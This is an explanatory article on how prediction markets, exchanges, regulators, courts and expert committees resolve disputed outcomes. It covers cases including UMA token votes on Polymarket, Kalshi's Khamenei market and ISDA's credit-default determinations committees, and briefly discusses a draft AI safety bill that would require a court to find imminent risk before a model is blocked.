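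Several people told DL News for its article *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* that token holders vote as they expect others to vote. Its reporters also saw a screenshot in which one holder admitted voting against their own view of a market. In 26 of the 30 disputes the outlet examined, the winning answer received at least 95% of the vote. Such lopsided results could come from voters following each other, but also from easy questions. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, maintains that the rules encourage people to vote for what they believe, because voters know they are entering a "den of snakes" and are wary of persuasion.

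Secret ballots don't stop voters from announcing their choices. In the Trump–Xi dispute, the holder whose announcement apparently moved the price controlled roughly 10% of the vote, according to Devor. The voters who switched sides after Polymarket's clarification may have found its reasoning convincing, or may have concluded that No would now win.

UMA warns voters that people in the Discord debate may be trying to profit and tells them to verify claims independently. Its voting app offers an AI-written summary that removes repeated arguments, which makes it harder to fake agreement by posting the same point many times. The summary doesn't check facts. UMA also advises voters to do extra research before voting against strong market odds. This is sensible if the odds reflect the evidence, but they may already reflect traders' guesses about the vote.

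### Conditional bribes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, showed how an outsider could exploit the need to match the majority. Suppose that voters on the winning side each receive a reward *P* and the others receive nothing. An attacker promises to pay *P* plus a small extra amount, *ε*, to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. A voter then faces these payoffs:

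| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | *P* | 0 |
| Vote for the false answer | *P* + *ε* | *P* |

Voting for the false answer pays more in both columns. If all the voters follow this incentive, the false answer wins, the condition for the bribe isn't met, and the attacker pays nothing. The attacker needs enough money to make the promise believable, for example by locking it in a blockchain contract, but gets it all back if the attack succeeds.

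UMA's *Known Issues* analyses a variation in which the attacker pays the bribe whichever side wins. In this model, UMA issues a reward of *r* per token and shares the total among the honest voters. If half of the voters are honest, each receives 2*r*, so any bribe above 2*r* is enough to tempt them. UMA proposes that token holders raise *r* whenever somebody offers a bribe, because a corrupted system would make their tokens worthless.

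That defence would have to work within the 48 to 96 hours that a vote lasts, whereas an ordinary proposal to UMA's token holders includes a five-day poll before the binding vote. Raising the reward is also less effective against a conditional bribe, because the attacker can raise the bribe in response without expecting to pay it.

UMA has since replaced the reward in this model with the 0.1% penalty. Under the 65% rule, voting with the losing side instead of the winning side now costs a voter at most about 0.15% of their stake, counting both the penalty and the forgone share of the losers' penalties. Compensating voters for that difference would cost far less than buying their tokens.

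Voters who take a bribe also risk lowering the value of the tokens they keep. Someone with 1,000 tokens can reasonably assume that their vote won't change the result, and take the bribe. Someone with 10% of the vote has more reason to worry that taking it would damage confidence in UMA and make their tokens worth less. Concentrated ownership therefore gives some protection against bribes, but it also leaves an attacker with fewer people to persuade.

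### What it must cost to control the vote

An attacker could also buy enough tokens to control the vote. Suppose the attacker buys *T* tokens at an average price *c*, and after the false ruling the tokens lose a fraction *d* of their value. The cost of the attack is *d* × *T* × *c*, since the attacker can sell the tokens for whatever they are still worth. The same tokens can vote in every dispute that is open at the time, so the attacker pays this cost once and collects the gains from all of them. If *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on are the gains from each dispute, the system is secure against such an attacker only when:

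*d* × *T* × *c* > *G*₁ + *G*₂ + *G*₃ + …

In UMA's version of this condition, acquiring 51% of the tokens must cost more than anyone could make by corrupting the vote. This implicitly assumes that *d* equals 1, meaning the tokens become worthless after an attack. If they lost only a tenth of their value, the attack would cost a tenth as much.

Devor reports that all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, and that the price had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak. At that price, 51% of the tokens would cost about $23 million. Buying that many would push up the price, but an attacker would need fewer because only staked tokens vote.

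Meanwhile, the sums in dispute had grown. In April 2026 alone, token votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a dispute over a $345 million market on peace with Iran. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports both the bitcoin dispute and one over a $237 million market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wore a suit.

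Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, because traders can buy and sell the same share many times. But an attacker who spent $23 million on tokens and lost it all would break even by winning about 7% of the Iran market's volume. These figures give little reason to think that UMA's condition holds comfortably, though they don't prove that an attack would be profitable.

The sum also has to include markets that nobody has disputed yet. Anyone can challenge a correct proposal, so an attacker with enough votes could force a ruling on one of these markets by posting two $750 bonds. UMA acknowledges that it also can't count contracts that copy its rulings without registering, even though they increase what an attacker can win.

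### The Ukraine minerals market

The best-known alleged attack on a UMA vote involved a March 2025 contract on a US–Ukraine minerals deal. The contract resolved Yes without a qualifying agreement, even though Polymarket had told the token holders that a Yes ruling would be premature.

Suspicion fell on a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which voted Yes. Coinlive, citing the news site CoinDesk, reports that the wallet held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, which cost more than $2 million to accumulate and made it one of the five largest stakers. At least 5 million tokens must take part in a vote, so the wallet's share was at most about 26%. UMA required only a simple majority at the time, but Yes still needed at least 1.2 million tokens from other wallets. The owner of BornTooLate.eth may have controlled some of those wallets too.

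The known winnings were small compared with the wallet's UMA holdings. The most successful trader made just over $55,000, and the least successful lost about $73,000. If the wallet's owner was also the top winner, a fall of less than 3% in the price of UMA would have cancelled out the profit.

BornTooLate.eth had started accumulating tokens more than a year earlier, and somebody who already owns tokens doesn't have to buy them again for each attack. Comparing the price of the tokens with these winnings would therefore have wrongly suggested that the market was safe. If the false ruling left UMA's price unchanged, the vote cost BornTooLate.eth nothing. If Yes had lost, the penalty would have been about 1,300 tokens, or roughly $2,000.

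There are signs of an organised attempt to win the ruling. A source with direct knowledge told DL News that somebody deliberately timed the Yes proposal for a weekend, when fewer people were paying attention. People then allegedly flooded the Discord debate with calls to vote Yes. A pseudonymous investigator found that the wallet behind the proposal had bet $200,000 on Yes.

A trader known as 50-Pence admitted making the proposal but denied cheating. He argued that the US Treasury Secretary had announced a deal on television, and that its later collapse didn't change this. This defence is weak because, by his own account, the Secretary spoke of having a deal "tomorrow".

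But people can sincerely hold a weak view, and BornTooLate.eth's owner may have had different motives from 50-Pence's. These accounts contain no evidence that the owner had bet on the market. The owner may have believed the argument for Yes, or expected Yes to win after the Discord campaign and voted with the likely majority to avoid a penalty. The evidence for a coordinated campaign is therefore stronger than the evidence that one large holder bought the result.

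Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but refused to issue refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

Polymarket had acted differently in 2024, after a dispute over whether Donald Trump's son Barron had helped create a crypto token called DJT. UMA's voters overwhelmingly ruled No. Polymarket said UMA had got it wrong, according to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA's resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*, and refunded traders. Lambur told DL News that the evidence was ambiguous and that voters had chosen "the least bad answer". Polymarket disagreed with UMA's voters in both cases but compensated traders in only one, so traders who lose to a bad ruling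 can't count on a refund.

After the minerals ruling, Polymarket promised better monitoring, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. In May 2025, UMA raised the required agreement from a simple majority to 65% and began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside its voting app. The higher threshold makes a false ruling harder to force, but it lets anyone with slightly more than 35% of the staked tokens block a correct one.

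### Voters with bets on the outcome

In May 2026, two newspapers published analyses of blockchain records to see whether UMA's voters had money on the markets they were judging. Chepkova reports that The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

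Bloomberg also found that nine wallets held about half of the voting power, according to CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. MEXC, a crypto exchange, adds that the analysis covered more than 6,400 addresses over three years, and that the nine wallets were on the winning side of nearly every dispute in which they voted. Their votes may have decided those disputes, but their owners may also be good at judging the evidence or predicting the majority. With about half of the votes, the nine wallets could together block a ruling under the 65% rule, but they would need other votes to force one.

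Barron's randomly sampled 50 Polymarket markets that UMA's voters had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, Devor found voters with active bets on the market they were deciding, and in every case they voted for the outcome that would pay them. The Trump–Xi market had two such voters. Both had bet on No and voted No, which was also the answer that Polymarket's clarification supported.

Barron's figure of 72% is much higher than the Journal's one in five. A random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the gap. The newspapers may have used different methods to link wallets to traders, or counted different kinds of dispute.

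Either figure alone establishes a conflict of interest. Polymarket describes UMA's token holders as impartial, but nothing in the voting rules prevents them from judging their own bets. Showing that the conflict led to false rulings is harder, because an honest trader and a dishonest one could leave the same record on the blockchain. Someone who believes the answer is Yes has good reason both to buy Yes shares and to vote Yes, and someone who changes their mind can sell the shares before voting.

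A better test would start with an independent judgment of each disputed question. Researchers could then check whether voters with bets were wrong more often than other voters, and whether the result would have changed if UMA had excluded the bettors' votes. On the second point, Lambur told Barron's that the interested votes had not shifted any outcome and were "meaningless to the final resolution". Even if he is right, voters can also influence each other, and subtracting a trader's tokens from the total doesn't remove the effect of that trader's arguments or announcements.

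Polymarket replied that the penalties for incorrect votes create "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets a voter holds. This is hard to accept because a voter with 100,000 tokens risks about $51, and even a modest bet could be worth more. The penalty also falls on voters on the losing side, so it won't deter a trader who expects a false answer to win.

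Some voters openly defend their conflicts of interest. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he held positions, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Traders do have a reason to study the rules and evidence closely, but UMA could keep their expertise by letting them join the debate but not vote.

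### How often markets reach a vote

Published figures on disputes measure different things and are easy to confuse. One market can produce several proposals, and only a second disputed proposal leads to a binding vote.

| What the source counted | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all Polymarket markets that triggered a UMA vote | 0.21% | 12 months to May 2026 | Devor |
| UMA votes connected to Polymarket | 354 | March 2026 | Devor |
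| Contracts settled by a vote | 230 | April 2026 | Outlook Money |
| Markets that triggered arbitration | More than 1,150 | January to mid-May 2026 | Chepkova |

There can be more votes than contracts settled by vote, because the first disputed proposal goes to a vote even though the market ignores the result. A vote that fails to reach the 65% threshold can also carry over into another round. The 354 votes in March and 230 contracts in April are therefore not evidence that disputes were becoming less common. Disputes have increased over a longer period. March's total was more than triple that of a year earlier, and the 1,150 markets already exceeded the total for all of 2025.

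Barron's 72% figure on conflicted voters is a share of sampled markets that went to a vote, so it doesn't cover the more than 99% of Polymarket markets that never reach one.

### Changes since August 2025

Polymarket and UMA first tried to reduce disputes. PolymarketGuide's *What Changed?* explains that first-time proposers often submitted answers too early, which could stall a market for up to four days.

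On August 6, 2025, UMA let Polymarket limit proposals to approved addresses. The first list had 37 addresses, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. UMA later lowered the minimum to five proposals in six months but kept the accuracy requirement. The 95% is a share of each person's proposals, while the dispute rates above are shares of markets, so the two aren't comparable.

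Polymarket still tells users that anyone can propose an outcome, which remains true only for some markets. UMA advises people who want to join the list to build a record on those markets. Anyone can still dispute a proposal on any market.

Critics told The Block that the restriction made the system more centralised and that clearer market rules would do more to prevent disputes. The restriction addresses premature proposals, which caused most of the challenges that Liu and colleagues observed. It does much less to prevent false rulings like the one in the minerals market, because the same token holders still decide disputed cases.

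The change also gave Polymarket more control. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes a manager role that can set the bond, the dispute window and the list of approved proposers for each question. UMA identifies Polymarket as the manager, so the company could require a bond larger than $750 and a window longer than two hours for a valuable or ambiguous market.

Polymarket has also stopped using UMA for contracts on whether a price will rise or fall over a fixed period. These now settle automatically using price data from Chainlink, another blockchain service. In August 2026, Polymarket replaced single price snapshots for crypto contracts with averages over 30 or 60 seconds, which makes it harder to win a bet by briefly moving the price.

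The contracts Polymarket introduced in autumn 2026 keep the token vote but depend more on trusted staff. UMA's automated systems open each question and set its bond and dispute window. After the window or the vote ends, an approved resolver must finalise the result before the market can use it. OpenZeppelin found that the software sets no time limit for this step. If UMA's process gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve the market directly.

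An administrator with that power might stop a captured vote from determining a payout. Traders would then have to trust the administrator, and Augur's designers set out to avoid that kind of dependence on an operator. Most of the hardest cases still go to the token holders. In early December 2026, a contract on bitcoin wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, entered final review after users challenged two proposed Yes rulings, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

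## Rulings by exchange staff, regulators and courts

Kalshi's own staff settle every market, while Polymarket leaves that decision to token holders. Traders on Kalshi can't post a bond to challenge a result. They know that Kalshi is responsible for each ruling, but they also depend on its judgment when a contract's wording doesn't fit what happened.

### How Kalshi settles a market

Kalshi files each contract's terms with the CFTC and certifies that they comply with the law. The terms name the sources that will determine the outcome. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a template for sports results, ranks the sport's governing body first, then the competition's official website or data feed, then ESPN and other news organisations. Staff follow the highest-ranked source and ignore revisions made after the contract expires, so the bets stand even if a league strips a team of its title a year later.

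Kalshi can send unclear cases to its Outcome Review Committee. Under the January 2025 version of its rulebook, the committee has three members. At least two must be public directors, meaning board members without significant ties to the exchange. Members can't deliberate or vote on a matter in which they have an interest, a restriction that UMA's token holders don't face. Traders have no right to bring a case to the committee, and Kalshi's contract terms let the exchange start a review "at its sole discretion". DeFi Rate found no independent appeal process.

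Publicity seems to affect whether Kalshi corrects its mistakes. In January 2026, its staff wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. Traders who had bet on the San Francisco 49ers to win more than 10.5 games got their stakes back but no winnings, although the team won 12. Kalshi paid them in full after a journalist's posts about the error drew more than a million views. It rejected traders' complaints about a 2025 market on the Oscars' television audience, maintaining that its ruling was correct.

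A month after the football error, Kalshi had to decide whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage and appeared to mouth the lyrics. Kalshi's rules counted singing and dancing as a performance but excluded "just dancing in the background". The exchange declared the outcome ambiguous and, as its rules allowed, settled at the last traded price, paying Yes holders 26 cents a share and No holders 74 cents. Polymarket, whose contract relied partly on press consensus, paid Yes holders the full dollar. One Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC and asked for $3,700.

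Kalshi also has a possible conflict of interest. A sister company, Kalshi Trading, buys and sells contracts on the exchange, so the group's owners could gain or lose from a ruling. The rulebook requires the affiliate to operate separately and bars it from confidential information about settlements, but the two companies share at least one board member who works for the exchange. None of this is evidence that Kalshi has ruled in its affiliate's favour.

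Metaculus's administrators and Manifold's question writers also make their own rulings, but their mistakes are easier to undo. Metaculus administrators can recalculate the scores, and nobody has to return money unless a tournament has already paid its prizes. Manifold's moderators can correct a payout in play money. Kalshi pays winners in dollars, which they can withdraw, so to reverse a ruling it must recover money from customers or pay the other side out of its own funds. This gives it a financial reason to defend a ruling it has come to doubt.

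### The Khamenei market

In January 2026, Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with separate contracts for Iran's leader leaving office before March 1, April 1 and later dates. According to the summary on the trading page, a contract would resolve Yes if Khamenei left office before its date. But under the full terms, if he left solely because he had died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the "last traded price (prior to the death)". If no such price existed, or if Kalshi considered it unfair, the Outcome Review Committee would decide the payout. O'Boyle (2026) explains in *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* that the clause was meant to keep the market from becoming a contract on war or assassination, which Kalshi's staff say the exchange couldn't offer.

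The clause works neatly if everyone reads it. Let *a* be the probability that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and *d* the probability that he dies in office before it. A Yes share pays $1 in the first case and its own earlier price, *V*, in the second. Assuming the price doesn't move before the death, a fair price satisfies:

*V* = *a* + *dV*, so *V* = *a* / (1 − *d*)

If *a* is 1% and *d* is 30%, the share is worth about 1.4 cents, but someone who had read only the summary would value it at 31 cents. The clause therefore keeps the chance of death out of the price only if traders know about it, and those who don't can pay more than 20 times what the share is worth.

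US and Israeli air strikes on Iran began soon after midnight, Eastern Time, on February 28. Unconfirmed reports of Khamenei's death followed. Kalshi left the market open, featured it on its front page, and posted a clarification that the market would settle at the last price before "confirmed reporting of death".

This made matters worse because, once traders were nearly sure that Khamenei was dead, a share was worth whatever the last price before confirmation turned out to be. A price of 5 cents or 70 cents would be equally justified if it held until then. Somebody with a large holding could also have raised the payout on all of it by buying a few more shares at a high price just before confirmation. One well-known trader complained on Kalshi's chat server that the exchange seemed to have turned a "non-death market into an actual death market".

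Kalshi then issued a second clarification, calling the first "grammatically ambiguous" and saying that the relevant price was the last one before the death itself. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, Novian & Novian's *Risch v. KalshiEX LLC* (2026), Kalshi accepted an order from one of the plaintiffs at 2:51 p.m., paused trading at 2:59 p.m. and formally closed the market at 10:06 p.m., about seven hours after the pause. O'Boyle gives 19 hours, which is hard to reconcile with those times unless the count starts well before the pause.

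Kalshi still had to choose when to take the price, and it chose one minute before the strikes, according to Particle News' *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute*. At about that time, the March 1 contract traded at a little under 2 cents. Khamenei died in the strikes, so the last trade before his death may have come after they began, when traders already knew about the attack. The earlier price excludes any such trades and is probably fairer, but it is not what "prior to the death" most naturally means. The terms did let the committee decide on a different payout if the last price was unfair. Novian & Novian allege that Kalshi never adequately explained how it chose the timestamp.

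Adam Risch, one of the plaintiffs, bought 329 Yes shares in the March 1 contract on February 18 for $34.98, including fees. A Yes ruling would have paid him $329. If Kalshi had annulled the market and refunded everyone, he would have got his $34.98 back. At the settlement price, his shares were worth about $6.

Kalshi reduced these losses with reimbursements, but accounts of them conflict. In the email that Novian & Novian quote, Kalshi promised to refund all fees and to reimburse people who had bought after the death at more than the settlement price. It offered people who had bought earlier, like Risch, only the settlement price. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, later said that the company had reimbursed all net losses and that nobody had lost money on the market. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, reports that some traders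 posted records showing losses, and that a Kalshi employee replied that the reimbursements appeared as separate credits. Mansour put the cost to Kalshi at $2.2 million. According to O'Boyle, Kalshi gave up around $500,000 in fees.

Published figures for the market's trading volume also differ. Breen gives about $21.7 million, while Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026) gives more than $54 million. The complaint also gives about $54 million and specifies that this covers all the contract dates. Breen describes a contract with a single date, so the smaller figure is probably the volume for one deadline. Neither figure measures how much Yes holders lost.

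Risch and another trader sued Kalshi in federal court in California on March 5, alleging breach of contract, fraud and violations of consumer law. They want to represent everyone who held Yes shares when trading stopped. They allege that Kalshi displayed a prominent warning about the death clause only after the strikes had begun. In its email, Kalshi conceded that many users "did not have a full understanding of the rules". Mansour maintains that the clause was in the published rules from the start, and Breen found it in the terms that Kalshi had filed with the CFTC. Both accounts could be true, since the clause could have been in the full terms but missing from the summary that most people read.

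The complaint's portrayal of the clause as a way for Kalshi to avoid paying its customers is less convincing. On an exchange, traders who hold No pay those who hold winning Yes shares. A Yes ruling would have cost the No holders, who may have included Kalshi Trading, but not the exchange itself.

On March 2, Kalshi filed an amendment that added the death rule to its general rulebook. The exchange can now halt trading when it reasonably believes that a contract's main subject has died or is about to die. That would have let it halt the Khamenei market at the first reports of strikes. The trader who had complained about the first clarification wanted Kalshi to go further and cancel every trade made between the attack and the pause.

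Other exchanges avoided the problem by counting death as leaving office. PredictIt had a contract on whether Khamenei would leave office by May 1, and resolved it to Yes. Gemini had asked whether he would remain in office, and resolved its contracts to No. These rulings were simple, but the exchanges paid people who had in effect bet on a killing.

### Accountability and discretion

A trader who thinks Kalshi ruled wrongly can name the company responsible, complain to its regulator and sue it in a US court. UMA's voters are mostly anonymous and rule collectively. Kalshi also had money and a reputation to protect, which probably explains why it paid $2.2 million that its rules didn't require. Polymarket made no such payment after the Ukraine minerals ruling.

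In an emergency, however, Kalshi's board or two of its managers can cancel a contract or alter its terms, with the chief executive's approval. The definition of an emergency is broad and includes any "unusual, unforeseeable, and adverse circumstance" that threatens orderly trading. Kalshi must tell the CFTC within 24 hours and record its reasons. It used its emergency rule in October 2025 to amend election contracts it had already certified, according to its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025).

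Such powers help when a source fails or a contract contains an obvious mistake, but they also make Kalshi's rulings harder to predict. The Khamenei traders faced two incompatible clarifications in one day, neither from an outside authority.

### What US regulators ask of an exchange

US law requires exchanges such as Kalshi to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In a March 2026 advisory, CFTC staff reminded exchanges of this standard and of their duty to monitor trading in real time, according to the law firm Katten (2026). For a contract that relies on a source, applying the standard means asking who could change the result, how easily, and whether anyone would notice. A contract that depends on one spot on an online map, like the Myrnohrad one, would be hard to defend under the standard, but Polymarket's international platform operates outside the CFTC's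 rules.

Exchanges mostly apply the standard to themselves. They can certify a new contract and list it the next business day. Katten reports that listings on registered prediction markets rose from about 1,600 a day in April 2025 to 162,000 a day in April 2026. The CFTC can't examine each listing closely, and many exchanges file one general template for a whole family of contracts.

In June 2026, the CFTC proposed more detailed rules for contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity. The agency can ban such contracts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Under the proposal, it would weigh several factors, including "settlement integrity". Ambiguous terms, or a result that insiders could learn early or influence, would count against a contract. Objective criteria, reliable data feeds and adequate procedures for resolving disputes would count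 in its favour. This could encourage Kalshi to create a proper appeals process, although the test wouldn't apply to vague contracts on other subjects.

Some of the CFTC's examples concern events that one person controls. The CFTC considers contracts on a single player's next action, or only on referees' decisions, likely to be contrary to the public interest. It considers contracts on final scores unlikely to be, because many people affect a score and anyone can check it.

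Another example, which closely resembles the Khamenei market, is a contract on whether a foreign leader will be out of office by a certain date. The CFTC would treat it as involving assassination, because an assassination could make it resolve to Yes. An exchange could avoid this by counting only certain kinds of departure, such as resignation, electoral defeat or natural death. It would still have to tell traders clearly what they would receive if the leader were killed, and Kalshi ran into trouble over this.

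The process would give an exchange a chance to defend itself. The CFTC would have to begin its review within 10 days of a listing and explain its concerns in writing, and would normally have 90 days to decide. Trading could continue during the review. If the agency missed the deadline, the contract would stay on the market. If it banned the contract, traders would probably have to close their positions and could lose any unrealised gains.

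These are still proposals. The CFTC took comments until July 27, 2026, and appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. A final rule would govern which contracts an exchange may list and how it should run them, but it wouldn't make the CFTC an appeal body for disputed outcomes, such as whether Cardi B performed.

### Courts as a source

When a forecasting question is about what a court will decide, the court is a source. A court can also become involved afterwards, if a trader who lost a bet asks it to overturn the ruling that settled the bet or to award compensation.

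Courts have several strengths as sources. Judges usually publish their decisions with reasons, which an adjudicator can read. US federal judges must step aside from a case in which they have a financial interest, however small. The losing side can usually appeal, and it has a strong incentive to expose a mistake.

An appeal can also overturn the first ruling. Arizona charged Kalshi with 20 misdemeanour counts of illegal wagering. In spring 2026, federal judge Michael Liburdi refused Kalshi's request to stop the prosecution and said it was too early to rule on whether federal law overrode the state's gambling laws, according to AP's *Judge rejects bid to stop Arizona's prosecution of Kalshi on wagering charges*. Days later, he paused the prosecution, as KSL's *Judge bars Arizona from regulating prediction market operators* reports. In May, he wrote in *KalshiEX LLC v. Johnson* (US District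 Court for the District of Arizona, 2026) that federal law does override state gambling laws for derivatives traded on CFTC-regulated markets.

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked whether Liburdi would block the prosecution. An administrator who resolved the question after the first decision would have ruled No, but the judge blocked the prosecution that same month or soon after. He was ruling on two separate requests, the first from Kalshi and the second from the federal government in a different suit. A careful question would specify the case, the type of order, and whether a temporary order counts. The May decision was itself a preliminary injunction, which lasts only until the court decides the full case or another court overturns it.

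A broad question such as "Are Kalshi's sports contracts legal?" is even harder to resolve this way, because courts disagree. In *United States of America v. State of Wisconsin*, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin denied the CFTC an injunction against the state's gambling laws. According to BCLP's *Sports event contract litigation generates bizarre results*, three Native American tribes in California asked a court to keep Kalshi's sports contracts off their land, and the court concluded that it had no jurisdiction. A contract that accepted "a US court ruling" as its source could resolve either way, depending on which ruling the adjudicator picked.

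Even a final verdict may not answer the question forecasters care about. An acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so a defendant who probably committed the crime can still be acquitted. In that case, a question about the verdict should resolve to Not Guilty, but a question about whether the defendant committed the crime should not automatically resolve to No.

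### Courts as an appeal

When a trader sues over a ruling, the court also decides narrower questions than the market did. On July 3, 2026, William Wood and Thomas Bush sued Polymarket in a New York state court over a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that Strategy disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. The contract named information from Strategy as its primary source, but it resolved No after a UMA vote.

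The plaintiffs say Polymarket changed the question by adding a clarification that effectively required public confirmation of Strategy's bitcoin sale by May 31. If the original wording was as they describe it, they have a strong case that Yes was the true answer. But the court also has to decide whether Polymarket broke a contract or misled its users, which may depend on what powers its terms gave it to clarify a market.

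Wood and Bush want the $1 a share they say they were owed, additional damages and an injunction, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). They could win compensation without changing the market's recorded outcome. In that case, a researcher who used that outcome to score forecasts would still have the wrong answer. Polymarket hadn't publicly responded when The Defiant reported the suit, and there appears to have been no decision on the merits by early December.

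The outcome of the Khamenei suit may not depend on whether Khamenei left office. A judge could agree that he had and still find for Kalshi, because the death clause determined the payout. The judge could also uphold the clause but find that Kalshi had advertised the market misleadingly.

Before ruling on such questions, courts often have to decide whether to hear the case at all, because many companies' terms require disputes to go to private arbitration. In a class action by Kalshi's users, a proposed timetable filed with the US District Court (2026) would give the defendants 45 days to respond to the complaint after the court denies their request for arbitration. *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, a judge found that the arbitration clause of Robinhood, a trading app, didn't cover claims about sports contracts.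 The ruling left the claims themselves to be decided later.

Cost is another obstacle to suing. Nobody would hire a lawyer to recover the $329 that Risch expected from his March 1 shares. A class action makes such a claim practical by combining it with thousands of others, but a small market may not have enough losing traders to interest a law firm. An exchange that rules badly in one of these markets has little reason to expect a lawsuit.

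### Asking a court to stop an AI model

A draft US bill on AI safety would give judges a harder job. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026.

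Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that part of the wording in a provision that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This reply didn't address the criticism that the government would have too little power to stop a dangerous model.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court. An agency that could block models on its own might favour companies with political connections, or punish those without them. A judge would have to hear both sides and give reasons, and the developer could appeal.

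But judges are used to deciding what has already happened, and here they would have to assess a disaster that hadn't happened yet. Most of the evidence would probably belong to the developer. The word "imminent" also sets a high bar. A 2% chance of a catastrophe within five years might be a good reason to hold back a model, but a judge could reasonably find that the catastrophe wasn't imminent. A strict standard reduces the chance that the government will block a safe model but increases the chance that a dangerous one will stay in use.

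The CFTC's proposal also places the burden on the regulator, and lets a contract trade while the agency decides. An exchange can refund any money traders lose if the agency is slow, but a court order can't retrieve the copies of a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

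## Expert panels and hired evaluators

A judge asked to stop an AI model would depend heavily on expert witnesses. Some systems let the experts decide instead, either as a panel that votes or as evaluators who inspect a company and report what they find. Experts may know the subject far better than a judge or a token holder. Whether their rulings deserve trust depends on who picks them, who pays them and what happens when they disagree.

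### Committees that rule on defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays compensation if the borrower goes bankrupt, misses a payment or suffers some other "credit event". Investors can trade swaps on companies, banks and governments that owe them nothing, so one ruling on whether a credit event occurred can move money between many firms.

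After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted this market overhauled quickly. The NZ Herald reports that executives of the largest swap dealers and investment firms met at Goldman Sachs's headquarters and gave themselves the job of ruling on credit events. The committees they created still make these rulings.

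Each committee covers one region. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, gives each one 15 voting members: 10 "sell-side" firms, mostly large banks that deal in swaps, and five "buy-side" firms, such as hedge funds. Three more firms take part as consultants, and ISDA acts as a non-voting secretary. Seats can be empty. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision*, a vote sheet on a change to the rules, lists only 14 firms, including JP Morgan, Citadel and Elliott Management.

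The majority a determinations committee needs depends on the question. Under the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 3 (Resolutions of a Convened DC)* (2020), a simple majority can settle a procedural point, such as the date a request for a ruling arrived. Deciding whether a credit event has occurred takes 80%, or 12 votes out of 15, according to ISDA (2012). The high threshold is meant to stop either the buyers or the sellers of protection from pushing a ruling through. All 10 dealers voting together would still need two of the investment firms to join them, and any four members can block a ruling.

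Suppose each of 15 members independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time. A simple majority would be wrong on about 0.4% of questions. The 12-vote rule would reduce wrong rulings to about one in a million questions, but it would leave 35% of questions without a ruling. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lets the committees send questions without a ruling to outside reviewers, whereas a failed UMA vote goes back to the same token holders.

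The NZ Herald reports that the committees appointed a three-person review panel only twice in their first six years. That is far less often than the calculation suggests, so either most questions are easy or the members tend to think alike. If they think alike, the one-in-a-million figure is worthless. For example, ten dealers that had all sold protection on the same borrower would share a reason to read the contract the same way.

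By design, members may have a financial stake in their rulings. Firms qualify because they trade swaps, so some will often gain or lose from a ruling. The system relies on members having different interests, and it publishes each firm's vote by name. Members therefore risk more embarrassment than UMA's mostly anonymous voters, but the published votes don't show how much each firm stood to gain or lose.

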